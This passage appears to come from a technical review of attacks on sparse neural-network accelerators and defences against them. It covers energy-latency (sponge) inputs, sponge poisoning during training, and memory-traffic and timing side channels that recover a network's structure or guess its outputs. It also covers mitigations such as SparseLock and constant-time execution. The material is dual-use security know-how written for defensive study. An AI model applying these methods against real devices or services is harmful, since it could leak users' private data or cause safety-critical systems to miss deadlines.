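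The energy-delay product is energy multiplied by time, so its increase overstates the increase in energy alone. Dividing the average product by the average slowdown suggests that each image took about 11% more energy with limited changes and 21% more with unlimited changes. A camera that processes a fixed number of frames per hour would drain its battery faster by up to that amount. A camera that runs continuously would process fewer frames instead, and its power draw might fall, because time per frame rises more than energy per frame.

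Missed deadlines are the more serious risk. In the paper's example, a car has about 600 milliseconds to detect an obstacle. The accelerator can process nearly 30 frames with VGG16 in that time, but only 21 under attack. A system designed to allow for the slowest clean image would still miss deadlines, because the lowest activation sparsity under attack was 1.58 to 1.78 times lower than the lowest on clean images.

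All of these measurements come from simulations. Krithivasan and colleagues wrote their own simulator of Cnvlutin, a 2016 research accelerator that skips zero activations. They also simulated SparCE, a general-purpose processor with added support for skipping zeros, where the attack increased running time by only 4% to 14%. Such a processor spends much of its time on other instructions, so having fewer zeros slows it less. The researchers expect newer accelerators to suffer more than Cnvlutin but did not test any.

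The attack exploits activations rather than the mask, and the paper does not describe any of its four networks as pruned. Knowledge of the mask could still help on hardware that skips both zero activations and zero weights. On such hardware, each nonzero activation requires one multiplication for every surviving weight it feeds, so an attacker with the mask could weight each activation by its number of surviving connections instead of using one value for the whole layer. This extension is an inference from the formula and has not been tested experimentally.

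### Preparing the inputs, and training a slow model

The attack took 20 minutes to make each image for VGG16 on one GPU, so it suits stored files better than live video. A single pattern that slowed the network on every image would be far more practical, but the paper does not test one.

An attacker without the target model can prepare images on a substitute. On three unfamiliar CIFAR-10 networks, these images reduced activation sparsity only 10% to 12% less than images prepared on the networks themselves. But accuracy fell by nearly 60%, which would reveal the attack. Krithivasan and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which queries the target network repeatedly and adjusts each misclassified image until the network gives its original answer again. With no limit on changes to the image, this version made the network take 1.24 to 1.5 times as long to run, but preparing one ImageNet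 image took 78 minutes.

The researchers also tested four defences meant to restore the lost zeros: setting small activations to zero, reducing the input's precision, compressing it as a JPEG and training the network on attacked images. Activation thresholds that did not reduce ordinary accuracy had almost no effect on the attack. Thresholds that lowered accuracy by 5% weakened it by only 6% to 8%, and reducing the input's precision or compressing it did no better. The defences failed even though the attacker did not adapt to them. But the tests allowed unlimited changes to the image, so the defences might work better against subtle changes.

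Researchers have since applied the same idea to training, under the name sponge poisoning. The attacker rewards nonzero activations while training the model, so that it produces fewer zeros even on ordinary images. This suits the malicious supplier from earlier sections, who can't control which images the device will process. A developer can find evidence of the attack without a trigger by comparing the model's activation sparsity on ordinary images with that of a clean model of the same design.

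### Recovering a network's structure from memory traffic

Ordinary images also differ in how many zeros they produce. Krithivasan and colleagues found that the running time of one CIFAR-10 network varied by nearly 10% across 500 images. Someone who can observe these differences may be able to learn what caused them.

The simplest target is the network's structure, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. An attacker may use it to train a substitute model, like those in the attacks on compressed models described earlier. Encryption hides the contents of main memory but not the addresses the chip uses or the amount of data it moves. In a dense network, an attacker can often work out the structure from these. When the chip reads back an address it has just written, one layer has finished and the next has begun. The amount of data moved between one layer boundary and the next gives the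 layer's dimensions.

Pruning breaks this method, because the memory a compressed layer takes up no longer depends only on its dimensions. At 95% sparsity, the 512 by 512 layer from the previous section keeps about 13,100 weights, the same number as a 256 by 256 layer at 80% sparsity. An attacker who measures only the traffic can't tell the two layers apart.

HuffDuff (Yang, Nair and Lis, 2023) gets around the problem by choosing the inputs. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) explains and reproduces the attack. The attacker sends an image that is zero everywhere except at one pixel and measures how much data the accelerator writes. Because the accelerator leaves out zeros, this shows how many output values are nonzero. The attacker then moves the pixel and measures again.

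The number of nonzero outputs depends on how close the pixel is to the edge. A convolutional filter slides along the input and multiplies a few neighbouring values at a time, so a pixel in the middle affects as many outputs as the filter has weights. Near the edge, some of those outputs would lie outside the image, so the count is lower. For a one-dimensional filter with three weights, moving the pixel inwards from the edge gives the counts

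2, 3, 3, 3, …

and for one with five weights, it gives

3, 4, 5, 5, …

The count stops rising at the second position for three weights and at the third for five. Pruning changes the counts but not necessarily this point. If a five-weight filter becomes (0.4, 0, 0.7, 0, 0.2), the counts are

2, 2, 3, 3, …

and still level off at the third position. The method would fail on a single filter that had lost its outermost weights, since the filter would look smaller than it is. A layer usually has many filters of the same size, however, and pruning is unlikely to remove the outermost weights from all of them.

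In a two-dimensional image, the attacker moves the pixel across the rows and columns. The edge effect is clearest in the first layer and weakens in deeper ones, although Shrivastava and Sarangi still found some information there. For pruned versions of VGG16 and ResNet18, they report that HuffDuff reduces the number of possible structures to between 40 and 70. Without the attack, there are roughly 10⁹⁸ possibilities for VGG16 and 10⁹⁶ for ResNet18. An attacker with enough computing power could train a network with each remaining structure and keep the best.

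HuffDuff mainly recovers filter sizes. It does not recover the values of the weights, and the attacker cannot tell from a filter's size which of its weights survived pruning. The attacker must feed the accelerator artificial images and monitor its memory bus, which generally requires owning a copy of the device. In their review of hardware attacks, Lee and colleagues distinguish attackers who can reach only the memory and the bus from those who can attack the chip itself, and HuffDuff needs only the first kind of access. It is most useful against a model that the developer has encrypted well, because an attacker who can copy an app's model, as Sun and colleagues did with many Android apps, also gets its structure and pruning mask.

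### Guessing what the device saw

The same traffic can reveal the network's outputs. *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) studies dynamic pruning, in which the activations that are skipped depend on the input. The pattern of skipped activations can therefore reveal something about a particular image, unlike a fixed mask on the weights.

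The attacker has a copy of the trained network, for example because it is public, and can see which memory addresses the victim's accelerator reads and writes. The data itself is encrypted. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs many images through the copy and records how many nonzero activations each channel of each layer produces, along with the network's answer.
2. The attacker trains a small classifier to predict the answer from these counts.
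3. The attacker works out the counts for the victim's image from the memory traffic and gives them to the classifier.

Suppose a layer has four channels, and an image of a cat typically produces 40, 5, 22 and 0 nonzero activations in them, while an image of a lorry produces 8, 31, 20 and 12. An attacker who observes counts of roughly 38, 7, 21 and 1 can guess that the input is a cat without seeing the image.

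Wu and colleagues tested this on networks whose zeros come from ReLU. They also tested a simple defence that hides exact counts. It divides each channel's activations into groups of 8 or 16, much as an ordinary processor cache fetches several values at a time, and reveals only how many groups contain a nonzero value. The table shows how often the attacker's first guess matched the victim's answer.

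| Network and dataset | Random guessing (%) | Exact counts (%) | Grouped counts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.1 | 24.4 | 19.7 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 64.1 | 40.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 40.0 | 31.5 |

Grouping weakened the attack, but every result stayed far above chance. If half of the activations were zero at random, only one in 256 groups of eight would be entirely zero, and the number of nonzero groups would hardly vary. The attack probably still worked because zeros cluster. For example, a channel that responds to wheels is likely to be zero in every part of the picture that has no wheel.

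An attack can also work with less detailed information. In another test, a network processed CIFAR-10 images using Feature Boosting and Suppression, which skips whole channels chosen separately for each image. The attacker learned only whether the network skipped each channel (one bit per channel) and still guessed 61.6% of the answers correctly.

Wu and colleagues simulated the attacks and left open whether they would work on real systems. They also assumed that at least one layer's activations are too large for on-chip memory, so the traffic is visible from outside the chip. A small network on a device with enough on-chip memory would not expose its traffic this way, though they said shared caches can leak similar patterns.

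Later attacks use timing, which an attacker can sometimes measure without access to the memory bus. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) uses it to predict the classifications of embedded networks that exploit sparsity. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a timing leak in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions, a matrix accelerator built into server processors. The accelerator's running time depends on the values it multiplies. This is evidence that value-dependent timing also occurs in commercial hardware, though in servers rather than edge devices.

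Aysu, Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues (2026) present FeatureBleed, an attack on services that add private data to a request before passing it to a model. For instance, a shop's recommendation system might look up a customer's records. Zero-skipping makes the response time depend on the added data, and the attacker infers that data from the total time alone, without measuring power or sharing a cache with the victim. FeatureBleed targets servers, but the mechanism could apply to any device that combines a user's request with stored personal data and skips zeros when it runs the model.

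### Doing the same work for every input

Constant-time execution makes a device do the same work for every input. The device can still skip zero weights, because their positions never change, but it can't skip zero activations. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, it would do 100,000 multiplications instead of 50,000. Activation sparsity ranged from 48% to 74% in the four networks of Krithivasan and colleagues, so giving up activation skipping would multiply the arithmetic by roughly two to four.

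Constant-time execution has the same effect on every ordinary image as the worst possible sparsity attack, one that leaves no zero activations. Designers whose devices must process each image by a strict deadline have to plan for that case anyway, so they may lose little by accepting it. The loss is much greater for a battery-powered camera, where the main goal is to save energy.

If the accelerator also stores its activations uncompressed, HuffDuff's counts no longer vary. But the size of the activations then reveals each layer's dimensions, as it does in a dense network, so a design that hides the input could make the model's structure easier to find.

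Padding adds less delay when it only has to hide timing differences between ordinary inputs. After each fast run, the device could wait until it has taken as long as it would on the slowest ordinary image. In the CIFAR-10 network whose running time varied by nearly 10%, this would add at most about 10% to a run. The device would still save the energy of the skipped multiplications. But the wait would not hide memory traffic, and an input designed to remove zeros could still take longer than the slowest ordinary image.

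Padding a network's structure adds substantial overhead and may not protect it. NeurObfuscator, an earlier defence for dense networks, widens layers, enlarges filters or adds extra layers to mislead anyone who watches the traffic. On a sparse accelerator, much of this padding is zeros, which the hardware compresses away. The number of nonzero outputs stays the same, so Shrivastava and Sarangi argue that HuffDuff would still work. Encrypting the weights does not change that number either.

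### SparseLock's fixed-size bins

Shrivastava and Sarangi's defence, SparseLock, keeps the compression but hides how well each piece of data compresses. It divides weights and activations into tiles, compresses and encrypts each tile, and packs the tiles into bins of 60 kilobytes. The chip reads and writes only whole bins, and it fills any empty space in a bin before writing it, so an observer can't tell how many tiles are inside. A small table in protected memory records where each tile is.

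In simulations of dense and pruned versions of VGG16 and ResNet18, compression alone made the accelerator 2.5 times as fast as the baseline, cutting the running time by 60%. The full SparseLock defence, which also hides the traffic, made it 1.7 times as fast, cutting the running time by 41%. Hiding the traffic used up about a third of the time that compression had saved. NeurObfuscator's three methods were on average 2.88 times slower than SparseLock. DNNCloak, which adds fake memory accesses, was 1.7 times slower according to one passage in the paper, but other passages give SparseLock's advantage as about 47%.

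Shrivastava and Sarangi found SparseLock's traffic nearly as uninformative as random data. One measure of how much the traffic reveals about a layer was within 6.8% of its value for a random source. They also tried HuffDuff against the defence, and it failed. This is good evidence that SparseLock stops the existing attack, but they did not design a new one to exploit the bins. The number of bins still grows with the amount of data, so a large enough difference between two inputs could remain visible. Their tests on sparse networks also do not cover an attacker who tries to predict the network's answers, as Wu and colleagues did.

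SparseLock would not stop attacks that slow a device down, because an input that produces more nonzero activations would still need more multiplications and fill more bins. A device can detect such an attack by monitoring its running time or energy use, as Krithivasan and colleagues suggest, but detection does not recover the lost time. The device would also need a fallback, such as a smaller model or a lower frame rate.

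Attackers also exploit signals other than the volume of traffic, and these need different defences. *NeuroPlug* (2024), a later design for protecting accelerators, lists computing time and the gap between writing and reading an address among these signals. On microcontrollers and similar edge devices, someone nearby can also record power use or electromagnetic emissions. Cryptographers counter this by splitting secret values into random parts or shuffling the order of operations. *MACPruning* (2025) notes that both techniques often slow neural networks considerably, because a network performs far more operations on secret values than a cipher does. It proposes a defence based on pruning, in which the device skips different operations from one run to the next.
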